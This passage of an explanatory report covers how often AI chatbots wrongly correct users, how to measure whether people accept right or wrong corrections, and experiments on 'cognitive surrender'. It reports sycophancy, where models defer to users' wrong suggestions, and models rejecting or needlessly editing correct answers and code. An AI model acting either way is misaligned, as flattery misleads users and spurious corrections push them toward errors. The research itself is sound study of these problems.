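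A very strict model has the opposite problem of rejecting many right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of systems that grade AI answers, cites one that accepted 2% of wrong mathematical answers but rejected 39% of right ones. If it rejected an ordinary user's answer, that answer would be only about 52% likely to be wrong.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy may also make chatbots wrongly correct users more often. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that defer less to users also tend to be less willing to revise their answers in light of other information, even when their first answer was wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that starting models' replies with "Wait a minute" made them object to more false statements, but some of the models also objected to more true ones.

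### How often models correct users who are right

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) provide the closest match to f in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They asked 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, first alone and then with an answer suggested by the user. When a model could answer a question and the user suggested the correct answer, the model still gave a wrong one 4.5% of the time. This rate ranged from 3.5% for geography to 6.4% for science and technology, so 5% is a fair guess for f on questions the model can answer.

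When a model had got a question wrong by itself, it adopted the user's right answer only 53% of the time and contradicted it the other 47%. The overall share of right answers that a model contradicts, f, therefore depends on how much of the subject the model knows. On these figures, f would be about 9% if the model knew nine answers in ten, and about 26% if it knew half of them. The models replied in a word or a phrase, so they corrected users only by implication.

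The same experiments give a rough value for h. Models that knew the answer kept it about 80% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one, and models that didn't know it reached the right answer only 10% of the time. On a subject where the model knows half the answers, h is about 45%, and h/f is below 2. An ordinary user whose mistakes are unrelated to the gaps in the model's knowledge should then keep her own answer when it conflicts with the model's, because hers is right more often in those cases.

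Sathyanathan and colleagues' results give an upper limit on f, the rate of false corrections, for a stronger model. Averaged over all five wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 74% of false claims and failed to agree with 14% of true ones. Some of those failures were neutral replies, so f was below 14%. Even if f were 14%, an ordinary user whom the model corrected would have a 70% chance of being wrong, and an expert a 22% chance. GPT-5 Mini failed to agree with 26% of true claims.

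Models can be much worse when asked to find faults. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix the problem. In a test with only 15 correct database queries, *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) found that one model flagged 47% of them as defective and two others flagged none. For Chinese professional writing, *CLFEC* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 in one set-up made about 1.15 edits per 100 characters in passages with no errors, while passages with a mixture of real errors needed only 0.72. When the model worked as an agent instead, its needless edits fell to 0.39.

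A user who writes "find the mistakes in this" should therefore expect a higher f than one whom the chatbot corrects in passing. Most of the models in these studies are weaker than the best ones now available. Newer models answer more questions correctly, which should lower f on factual questions, but we can't infer from this how they behave when someone asks them to find faults in good work.

### What a check is worth

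Suppose the ordinary user would lose 100, in money or any other unit, by accepting a wrong correction. She has a 16% chance of making that mistake if she accepts, so her expected loss is about 16. A decisive check would remove that loss, so it is worth up to about 16 to her and up to about 8 to the beginner.

The expert would reject the correction by default. If wrongly rejecting it also costs 100, her expected loss is 39, so the check is worth more to her than to either of the others. In general, a user should work out the expected loss from accepting and from rejecting, and run the check if it costs less than the smaller of the two.

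The two losses often differ. Suppose the nurse is an expert at dose calculations, so the chatbot's correction has a 39% chance of being right, and that the harm from a tenfold overdose of this drug is 1,000 and the harm from a dose ten times too small is 100. Her expected loss is 387 if she rejects the correction and 61 if she accepts it. With no way to check, she should give the smaller dose even though she thinks her own figure is more likely to be right. If too little of the drug were the greater danger, rejecting the correction could be the better choice. But she can redo the sum in a minute, and the loss from that delay is far less than 61. For the student, whose mistake would spoil one line of a draft, even a quick search may not be worth the trouble.

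A check is useful only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the ordinary user shows her original answer to a second AI with the same h and f, whose errors are independent of the first one's. If the second AI does not object, the chance that she was wrong falls from 84% to 68%, so she should still accept the correction. She needs a more reliable check, such as a reference book. The expert gains more from the second AI, because a second objection would raise the chance that she was wrong from 39% to 88%, and she should then accept the correction instead of rejecting it.

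These figures overstate the value of second opinions, since AI models share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about published texts in which an official correction had changed the answer. When a model committed to either the original or the corrected answer, it gave the erroneous original 45% of the time. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous answer. One of these concerned a European Union regulation on plastics that touch food. Every model said that a certain test was not mandatory, as the original text stated, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. A food-safety lawyer who knew the right answer could consult all five models and find that they all disagreed with her.

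Anyone who does ask a second AI should ask the question without mentioning their own answer or the first AI's. Seo and colleagues found that a suggested answer influenced every model they tested. When the suggested answer was wrong, introducing it with "we think the answer is" cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points.

### Wrong replacements and wrong estimates

The formula gives the chance that the user was wrong, but the AI's replacement may be wrong too. The ordinary user has an 84% chance of having been wrong. If the replacement is right in 90% of such cases, it has a 75% chance of being right. She therefore has good reason to abandon her answer, but somewhat less reason to adopt the AI's. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, 137 of the faulty pieces of feedback went to students who had answered wrongly and 30 to students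 who had answered correctly. Some of those errors arose because the model marked answers wrong when students who had missed one step used a supplied value in the next, as the exam allowed.

Users also misjudge w, the rate at which they are wrong. An expert who thinks she is an ordinary user will believe that 84% of the corrections she receives are right, when the true figure is 39%. A beginner who thinks she is an expert will reject corrections that are right 92% of the time. Smaller misjudgements often do no harm, because with equal stakes anyone who is wrong more than about 8% of the time should accept corrections by default, but they do distort the user's estimate of the value of a check.

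A user's confidence in a particular answer is a better guide to whether to accept a correction than their general skill, if that confidence is accurate. Jones and colleagues' participants who averaged 95% confidence in a correct answer were in the expert's position. If the AI in the worked example had corrected them, they should still have thought they were probably right.

### When neither side is clearly more reliable

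Often a user cannot estimate h and f and knows only that the AI seems about as good as she is at questions of this kind. Philosophers call such an equal an epistemic peer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defines a person's peer as someone she expects, before any disagreement, to be as likely as she is to be mistaken if they disagree. He defends the equal weight view, which holds that when a peer disagrees with her, she should think it 50% likely that she is right.

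The formula gives the same result in a simple case. Suppose a user and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The AI contradicts the user 80% of the time when she is wrong and 20% of the time when she is right. With w at 20%, P is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, presents this as good news. People reason imperfectly from incomplete evidence, and disagreement gives them a chance to do better, though it often requires them to be much less confident. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores which side judged the evidence well. He argues that the original evidence still counts, along with the fact of disagreement. On his view, if the nurse's working is sound and the chatbot's contains a slip, her working favours her figure. Kelly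 seems right about what the evidence supports, but this helps the nurse only if she can find the slip.

Elga's rule is more flexible than splitting every difference. The user should ask what chance she would have given herself of being right, before working through the question, if she had known the circumstances of the disagreement. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 and the other $280, the first can be confident, because an answer that looks absurd is usually wrong. The nurse and the chatbot also differ by a factor of ten. If the chatbot's smaller dose would be absurd for any child, she has a reason to favour her own figure. But the chatbot may have called her figure absurd too, and if each has been right about equally often in such disagreements, she no longer has that reason.

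The user may also know something that the AI does not. In Elga's example, a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that I have been secretly seeding the clouds. I should believe what she would believe if I told her. Likewise, the writer knows what he meant to say, so his w on that question is close to zero. Even if w were 1%, a correction of the usual strength would leave only an 11% chance that he was wrong. But he is writing in his second language, and he may quite often be wrong about whether readers will understand the phrase.

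Elga's main argument for equal weight also applies to how users come to trust an AI. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them assumed in each disagreement that she was 70% likely to be right, she would end up convinced that she was the better judge, without having checked a single race. Elga calls this absurd, and says a similar argument rules out giving one's own judgement less weight than a peer's. A user makes this second mistake if they accept 50 corrections without checking any and conclude that the chatbot was right every time.

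## How acceptance can be measured

A user who accepts 50 corrections out of 50 has an acceptance rate of 100%, whether all 50 were right or only 10 were. To judge how well she is doing, researchers need to know which corrections were right and what she thought beforehand. They can arrange to know both in an experiment. Logs of real conversations show what people do when nobody has set them a task, but often don't show whether a user accepted a correction.

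### Answering before and after

Most experiments use the judge-advisor design, in which participants answer both before and after they see the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence. Without the initial answer, researchers cannot tell whether the AI changed participants' minds or agreed with what they already thought.

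The crudest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Suppose an AI agrees with 800 of a user's 1,000 answers and corrects the other 200. If she rejects every correction, she still agrees with the AI 80% of the time. The switch rate avoids this by counting only the cases in which the two disagreed at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which calls it the switch fraction, defines it as:

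switch rate = answers changed to match the AI's / answers that at first differed from the AI's

Her switch rate is 0%. People sometimes change their minds when asked the same question twice, so the AI does not cause every switch. Jones and colleagues expected about 3% of their confident participants to switch by chance. Careful researchers subtract a figure like this or include a group that answers twice without any AI.

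The switch rate suits questions with a few fixed answers. For estimates, psychologists use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a user guesses that a bridge is 100 metres long, the AI's estimate is 140, and she settles on 120, she has moved 20 of the 40 metres towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she did not move, 1 means she adopted the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. Logg and colleagues' figures of 45% for algorithms and 30% for other people are average weights of advice.

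The formula divides by zero when the AI agrees with the user's first answer, and it gives extreme results when they nearly agree. If the AI said 101 and the user moved from 100 to 105, the weight would be 5. Researchers usually cap the weight at 1 in either direction. Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5, because some people become more confident than the advice after combining it with what they know.

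An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the participants adopted the advice and half ignored it. Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments changed their answers in only 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the experiment, so an average would describe few cases well.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats the switch rate and the weight of advice as descriptions of what people do. It is harder to measure whether they were right to do it, because the switch rate is the same whether a user switches from a wrong answer to a right one or from a right answer to a wrong one.

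### Separating right corrections from wrong ones

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that keep these users apart:

relative AI reliance = right corrections accepted / all right corrections

relative self-reliance = wrong corrections rejected / all wrong corrections

A right correction here means that the person was wrong and the AI was right, and a wrong correction means the reverse. Relative AI reliance therefore equals the right-acceptance rate, and relative self-reliance equals 100% minus the over-acceptance rate. Shaw and Nave report a similar pair of follow rates in their work on cognitive surrender.

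Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the final answer can't then be used to tell which of them the person relied on. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies took an older approach, which counts any wrong final answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance. This includes cases where the person had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the difference matters ethically, because an AI that leads a competent person into a mistake is worse than one that fails to correct a mistake the person was already making.

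Suppose three users each receive 200 corrections, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. Users A and B both accept 152 of the right ones, but A also accepts 32 of the wrong ones and B only 8. User C refuses every fifth correction without reading it.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right corrections accepted (of 160) | 152 | 152 | 128 |
| Wrong corrections accepted (of 40) | 32 | 8 | 32 |
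| Raw acceptance | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| Right-acceptance rate | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Over-acceptance rate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Discrimination | 15 points | 75 points | 0 points |
| d′ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Right answers afterwards (of 200) | 160 | 184 | 136 |

Raw acceptance rates make A look slightly more compliant than B, and B look identical to C. Discrimination, the gap between the right-acceptance and over-acceptance rates, shows that B is very good at telling right corrections from wrong ones, A is poor at it, and C does not do it at all. User A rejects 8 wrong corrections and 8 right ones, so she ends with 160 right answers, the same number as if she had accepted everything.

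Researchers often want a single score. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, some add the two rates together, some divide one by the other, and some report them as a pair. When the rates are added, a person who accepts all advice and a person who rejects all advice both score 100. Another common score is the share of all cases that a person handles correctly, but if most of the advice is right, this score rises when people accept more advice of any kind, right or wrong.

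*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it is safer to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately than to rely on an overall score. In two comparisons, adding explanations to an AI's advice raised participants' overall score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. These gains don't show that participants judged the advice better. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently.

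Either rate can mislead when read alone. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI designed to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants rejected 71.9% of wrong corrections, and the researchers concluded that people were able to recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But the same participants accepted only 29.6% of right corrections. They rejected about 70% of corrections whether right or wrong, and their discrimination was between 1 and 2 points. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, acceptance of right corrections rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase, and discrimination rose to about 8 points.

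Before they saw the AI's verdict, those participants were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and they could not look anything up. Low discrimination can come from a lack of usable evidence as well as from carelessness. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for this by comparing people to the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own predictions with the AI's recommendations. If people score only slightly below that benchmark, it would be unfair to blame them for poor discrimination.

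High discrimination can mislead as well. A user who accepts corrections when she felt unsure of her answer and rejects them when she felt sure may discriminate quite well without reading the corrections, because she is more often wrong when she is unsure. To test whether people assess the correction itself, an experimenter could take participants who have all made the same mistake and randomly give half of them the right replacement and half a wrong one. If both halves accept equally often, their acceptance is uncritical in the strict sense that it does not depend on whether the replacement is right.

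### The signal-detection version

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply signal-detection theory to the person who receives the advice. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. In terms of corrections:

d′ = z(right-acceptance rate) − z(over-acceptance rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For user A, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(80%) is 0.84, so d′ is about 0.8. For user B, z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is about 2.5.

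d′ is based on a model in which each correction strikes the user as more or less convincing, and she accepts it if it passes some threshold. Right corrections are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are convincing too. If both groups form bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Given one right and one wrong correction at random, user A would find the right one more convincing about 71% of the time, and user B about 96%. A user with a d′ of 0 would do no better than chance.

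The height of the threshold is a separate matter, which the theory measures with the response bias:

c = −½ × [z(right-acceptance rate) + z(over-acceptance rate)]

A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting. User A's is about −1.2 and user B's about −0.4.

Discrimination in percentage points depends on both a user's threshold for accepting corrections and her ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Suppose user A raised her threshold to midway between the peaks without getting any better at telling corrections apart. She would then accept 66% of right corrections and 34% of wrong ones, so her discrimination would double to 31 points while her d′ stayed at 0.8. But she would end up with about 131 right answers instead of 160, because most of the corrections are right and she would refuse a third of those. A training course that made users more suspicious of all corrections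 could produce this result and appear to have worked.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Their discrimination of 14 points is almost the same as user A's, but the averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. They were worse than user A at telling right advice from wrong, and they tended to reject advice, whereas she tends to accept it. In these disagreements, the AI was right about 62% of the time and people's final answers were right about 52% of the time, so they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

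Some of these rates are estimates because, in four of the datasets, different people answered with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance from the difference between the groups. In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors diagnosed the same video clips at least two weeks apart, and may have changed some diagnoses for reasons unrelated to the AI. Most of the systems gave only a label or a probability. Jones and colleagues' participants, who could talk to their adviser, accepted far more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

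The formula for d′ fails for anyone who accepts every correction, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the standard repair, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. If a user accepts all 160 right corrections and all 40 wrong ones, the repaired rates are 160.5/161 and 40.5/41, which give a d′ of about 0.5 even though the user has shown no ability to tell right corrections from wrong ones. This result comes entirely from the unequal numbers of right and wrong corrections, so researchers should always report the raw counts beside d′.

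Small samples make all of these measures imprecise. With 40 wrong corrections, user A's discrimination of 15 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Experimenters can get more wrong corrections by making the AI wrong more often, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people may be warier of an AI that is wrong half the time than of one that is rarely wrong. Participants are also often unlike real users. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, 7 used a simulated AI, and many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

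### Pushback in real conversations

Researchers can study ordinary behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched it for replies in which the AI either challenged or explicitly endorsed a view the user had put forward as their own. To find challenges, Huang ranked the AI's replies with a text-matching program, took the top 0.6%, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the stance of each without seeing what the user wrote next. This produced 855 challenges and 922 endorsements that users had replied to.

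A challenge in this sense is somewhat broader than a correction, since it includes objections to opinions and some refusals. A second AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then classified each user's next message as pushback or not. Users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. They explicitly acknowledged the AI's point after 2.1% of challenges and 5.5% of endorsements. They said the AI had misunderstood the request after another 5.7% of challenges. In more than 70% of replies to challenges, users did none of these things.

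Disagreement therefore makes pushback more likely, but most users neither argue nor concede. Taken at face value, the figures imply an immediate acceptance rate between 2% and about 80%. The lower figure counts only users who said they accepted, and the higher one counts everyone who did not push back.

Huang also asked an AI judge whether each challenge was correct. Users pushed back against 19.3% of the correct ones and 23.8% of the incorrect ones, a gap small enough to be chance. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the challenges instead, the figures were 14% and 27%. The first result, if it held up, would suggest that real users are scarcely better than user A at noticing when the AI is wrong. But the two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and labelling mistakes mix right and wrong challenges together, which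 makes any real difference look smaller. Huang had also not planned this comparison in advance. The safest reading is that users push back somewhat more against wrong challenges than right ones, but nobody has yet measured the difference well.

The 20.5% is also uncertain, for several reasons:

- **Selection.** Huang kept only the clearest challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back against 8–10%.
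- **Missed disagreement.** On a public set of conversations with a recommendation system, the judge found only about 45% of the disagreements, and about 86% of what it flagged was genuine. If it made the same errors on WildChat, the true rate of pushback would be about 39%.
- **Users who left.** People who close the window after a challenge do not appear in the main sample. In 300 conversations that included them, pushback followed 14.0% of challenges and 6.7% of endorsements.
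- **Old models.** Nearly half the conversations date from 2023, when chatbots made more mistakes, so users may have had better reasons to object.

No human labelled the replies using Huang's definitions. The firmest result is that the rate was higher after challenges than after endorsements, because this holds whether or not the users who left are counted. But the AI did not challenge users at random, and the challenged conversations differed from the endorsed ones in length, period and topic.

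### How often Claude's users question it

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (February 2026) covers more recent conversations. The company took 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each from a single week in January 2026, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check them for 11 behaviours that the company considers signs of skilled AI use. In 15.8% of conversations, users questioned Claude's reasoning when it seemed unsound. They checked facts in 8.7% and pointed out that Claude might lack context in 20.3%.

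These figures are shares of conversations, not of corrections, so they are a limited measure of acceptance. Many of the conversations probably contained no correction. A figure of 15.8% would be impressive if Claude's reasoning had failed in only a fifth of the conversations and alarming if it had failed in nearly all of them, but Anthropic did not measure how often Claude was wrong. A user who raised one doubt in 30 messages also counts the same as a user who doubted every reply.

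Comparisons within the sample are more useful. About one in eight conversations produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for a finished piece of work such as a document or a program.

| | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| User questions Claude's reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| User checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| User identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21% |
| User clarifies the goal | 64% | 49.3% |

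People who wanted a finished product gave Claude more direction but challenged it less. Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem not to need checking. It also allows that accuracy may matter less in these tasks, or that users check the work elsewhere. The last explanation is quite likely for programs, because running the code is a stricter test than asking Claude to justify it, and that test doesn't appear in the conversation.

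Users who kept refining their request questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for those who did not. Anthropic therefore advises people to stay in the conversation. But a longer exchange gives users more chances to question something, which could explain some of the gap even if persistence doesn't improve their judgement.

### Why silence is not acceptance

Silence is as ambiguous as the nurse's "OK, thanks", and it can also mean that the user never noticed the correction. This is more likely than it sounds. *Pushback in a Haystack* sorted the phrases in models' replies into explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise and confirmation. When users mentioned something false while asking for information, 29.4% of replies mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, as did 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. The affirmation usually came first. In a study with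 300 people, readers took some replies that pushed back as neutral or even as agreement.

Counting silence as acceptance can make a careful user seem to accept corrections uncritically. User B rejects 32 of her 40 wrong corrections. Suppose she tells the chatbot so only a quarter of the time and otherwise silently keeps her own answer. The log then contains 8 objections and 32 silences, and a researcher who counts the silences as acceptance will give her an over-acceptance rate of 80%, the same as user A's. If she is equally quiet about the right corrections she rejects, her measured discrimination will be 19 points instead of 75.

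The opposite rule, counting only explicit agreement as acceptance, is just as bad. Applied to Huang's figures, it would imply that 98% of users resist challenges, when many of them probably changed the sentence and moved on.

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty when they searched WildChat for mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot can do. Someone who pastes in a link that the chatbot cannot open may believe that it can, or may be testing whether it can. The researchers decided that they could not infer beliefs from logs, so they recorded only the assumptions implied by each message. A study of acceptance should likewise record what users do with a correction, without inferring what they believe.

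### Why simulated users cannot stand in for people

Real logs are hard to interpret, so researchers could instead have an AI model play the user, correct it repeatedly, and then ask it about the corrections. Huang tested this kind of simulation by giving several models the same WildChat conversations and having them write the user's next message.

A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of challenges, not far above the real rate of 20.5%, but it pushed back just as often after endorsements, when the AI agreed with it. It acknowledged the AI's point after 15.9% of challenges, more than seven times the real rate. It pushed back against 49% of the challenges that the judge considered incorrect and 21% of those the judge considered correct, so anyone who used it to study acceptance would conclude that users are fairly good at spotting bad corrections.

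This is probably because the model knows more than the person it is playing. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the AI agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. Huang tried telling the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew, but its rate of pushback against incorrect challenges fell only from 53.7% to 52.0%. This either casts some doubt on the explanation or shows that a model cannot ignore what it knows when told to. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users, but it still did not respond to disagreement as people do.

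Other simulators pushed back too often or too rarely. On about 100 of the challenges, real users pushed back 21% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 43% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet and Opus came close to real users in how much more they pushed back after a challenge than after an endorsement, so a simulator can get this difference roughly right even when its overall rate of pushback is wrong.

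*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found errors in the opposite direction. The study compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the service agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

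Simulated users push back too much or too little depending on the model and the task, so researchers can't apply one standard correction. They would need data from real users to know what to correct, and with that data they would hardly need the simulator. Simulated users are still useful for testing whether a chatbot copes with objections, because that test measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than the users'.

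### A measure for conversation logs

A workable measure for logs must first find the corrections, including the indirect ones. Huang's method finds clear challenges efficiently but misses most of the others. O'Brien and colleagues offer a better model. They had an AI flag any of 11,429 programming conversations that might be relevant, then read all 754 flagged conversations themselves and kept 450. A study of corrections could do the same and also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many corrections the AI missed. It should record whether each correction was explicit or indirect, since users are more likely to overlook indirect ones.

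Next, judges have to decide whether each correction was right, without seeing how the user reacted, because a firm objection may make the correction look doubtful. The judges should be people with reference works or expertise, or at least several AI models from different companies, because a model from the same family as the chatbot may share its mistakes. They should answer two questions: whether the user was wrong, and whether the AI's replacement was right. They should also be able to answer that nobody can tell, as they would for the job applicant's odd phrase.

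Different coders, who do not know which corrections were right, then read the rest of the conversation and classify the user's reaction. They should read beyond the next message, because a user may adopt a correction several messages later without mentioning it. The categories below are few and concrete because loose definitions can lead coders to disagree. When O'Brien and colleagues began with 11 loosely defined categories, four sets of labels for the same 29 conversations agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). They then kept only eight categories that rested on clear cases.

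The counts in this table are invented, for a log with the same 160 right and 40 wrong corrections as before.

| Reaction | What the coder looks for | Right corrections | Wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | The user says that the AI is right | 8 | 1 |
| Silent adoption | The user's later text or request uses the AI's version | 56 | 11 |
| Question | The user asks for reasons or a source, or asks whether the AI is sure | 12 | 4 |
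| Objection | The user disputes the correction or keeps the original version | 20 | 8 |
| No evidence | The user leaves, changes the subject, or writes nothing that bears on it | 64 | 16 |

Questions such as "are you sure?" need their own category because the user has not yet accepted or rejected the correction. Huang counted them as pushback, which is reasonable in a study of pushback but would understate acceptance here. If a user objects and later gives way, coders should record both the first reaction and the final position.

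The results should then appear as ranges, separately for right and wrong corrections. Users accepted at least 64 of the 160 right corrections, or 40%. If everyone who asked a question or left no evidence also accepted, the figure would be 88%. For wrong corrections, the range is 30% to 80%. Discrimination could therefore range from −40 to 58 points, so this log is not enough to tell whether its users behave more like user A or user B.

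Researchers could narrow the range by dropping the unclear cases and assuming that silent users behave like the others. Acceptance rates would then be 76% for right corrections and 60% for wrong ones, but the assumption is weak because silent users may well be the ones who noticed nothing. It would be better to collect logs from tools that record what the user decided. A word processor records whether a suggested edit stayed in the final draft, and a programming tool records whether the user kept the new code. The student's essay would show which year she used, even if she never replied to the chatbot.

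## Cognitive surrender and the experiments behind it

In January 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania released three experiments in which they decided in advance when the chatbot would be wrong, which avoided the ambiguity of conversation logs. They also presented a theory of what happens when people stop thinking and take the AI's answer.

### A third system beside intuition and deliberation

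Many psychologists sort thinking into two kinds. People use System 1, which is fast and intuitive, to recognise a friend's face, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, to work out a restaurant tip. System 2 usually takes over when an intuition seems doubtful.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add System 3, reasoning that happens in an AI, outside the person's head. It can support the other two systems, for example by pointing out a contradiction that makes someone think again. It can also replace them, and Shaw and Nave call one form of this "cognitive surrender".

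Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task but keeps reasoning and fits the result into their own thinking. Someone who surrenders has at most a brief intuition, then adopts the AI's answer without verifying it. A nurse who calculates a child's dose on a calculator and asks herself whether the result is plausible is offloading. If she pastes the prescription into a chatbot and draws up whatever dose it gives, she has surrendered. They also describe an extreme case, autopilot, in which a person adopts the AI's output without even a brief intuition.

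They see surrender as broader than automation bias, which they treat as a set of specific errors. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since a person who follows a wrong directive without checking it fits both descriptions.

It is also debatable whether an AI is a "system" in the same sense as the other two. Intuition and deliberation are ways of thinking, whereas an AI is a source of answers, and people still have to use intuition or deliberation to decide whether to ask it and whether to believe it. A confident friend could also supply a ready-made answer. When an interviewer put a similar point to both researchers in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), they replied that no human expert is available at every hour, on every subject and for so little effort. Shaw, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), adds that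 AI shows few signs of doubt. These are good reasons to expect people to defer to AI more often than to other people, but the experiments included no human adviser, so they cannot show that deferring to an AI is different in kind from deferring to a person.

*Position* (2026) lists alternative theories from other theorists, including "System 0", in which AI shapes what people notice before they begin to think, and distributed cognition, which treats people and their tools as one thinking system. The experimental results do not depend on which theory is right.

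### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little thought. Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, quotes the classic example, which asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The right answer is 5p. The tempting answer is 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The experiments used seven puzzles of this kind, reworded because many people have seen the originals.

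In Study 1, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 chosen at random worked alone. The other 238 could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle, ask it whatever they liked, and enter any answer they chose. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, selected at random, with a short explanation. It sounded confident in both cases.

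Participants with access to the AI chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was giving the right answer and 31.5% when it was giving the wrong one. Those two figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. People with access also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone.

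Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, with odds about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. Those with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong answers, with odds about a quarter as high for each additional standard deviation. People who scored higher on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, opened the chat less often and did better when the chatbot was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, however, they were not reliably less likely to follow the chatbot.

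### The answer people would have given anyway

Romero calls the 80% follow rate for wrong answers perhaps the most important number in the study. That rate covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, people opened the chat and followed it on about 42%. The 80% rate also overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give. A participant who thinks the answer is 10p, asks the chatbot and reads 10p counts as having followed it, even though it didn't change their answer.

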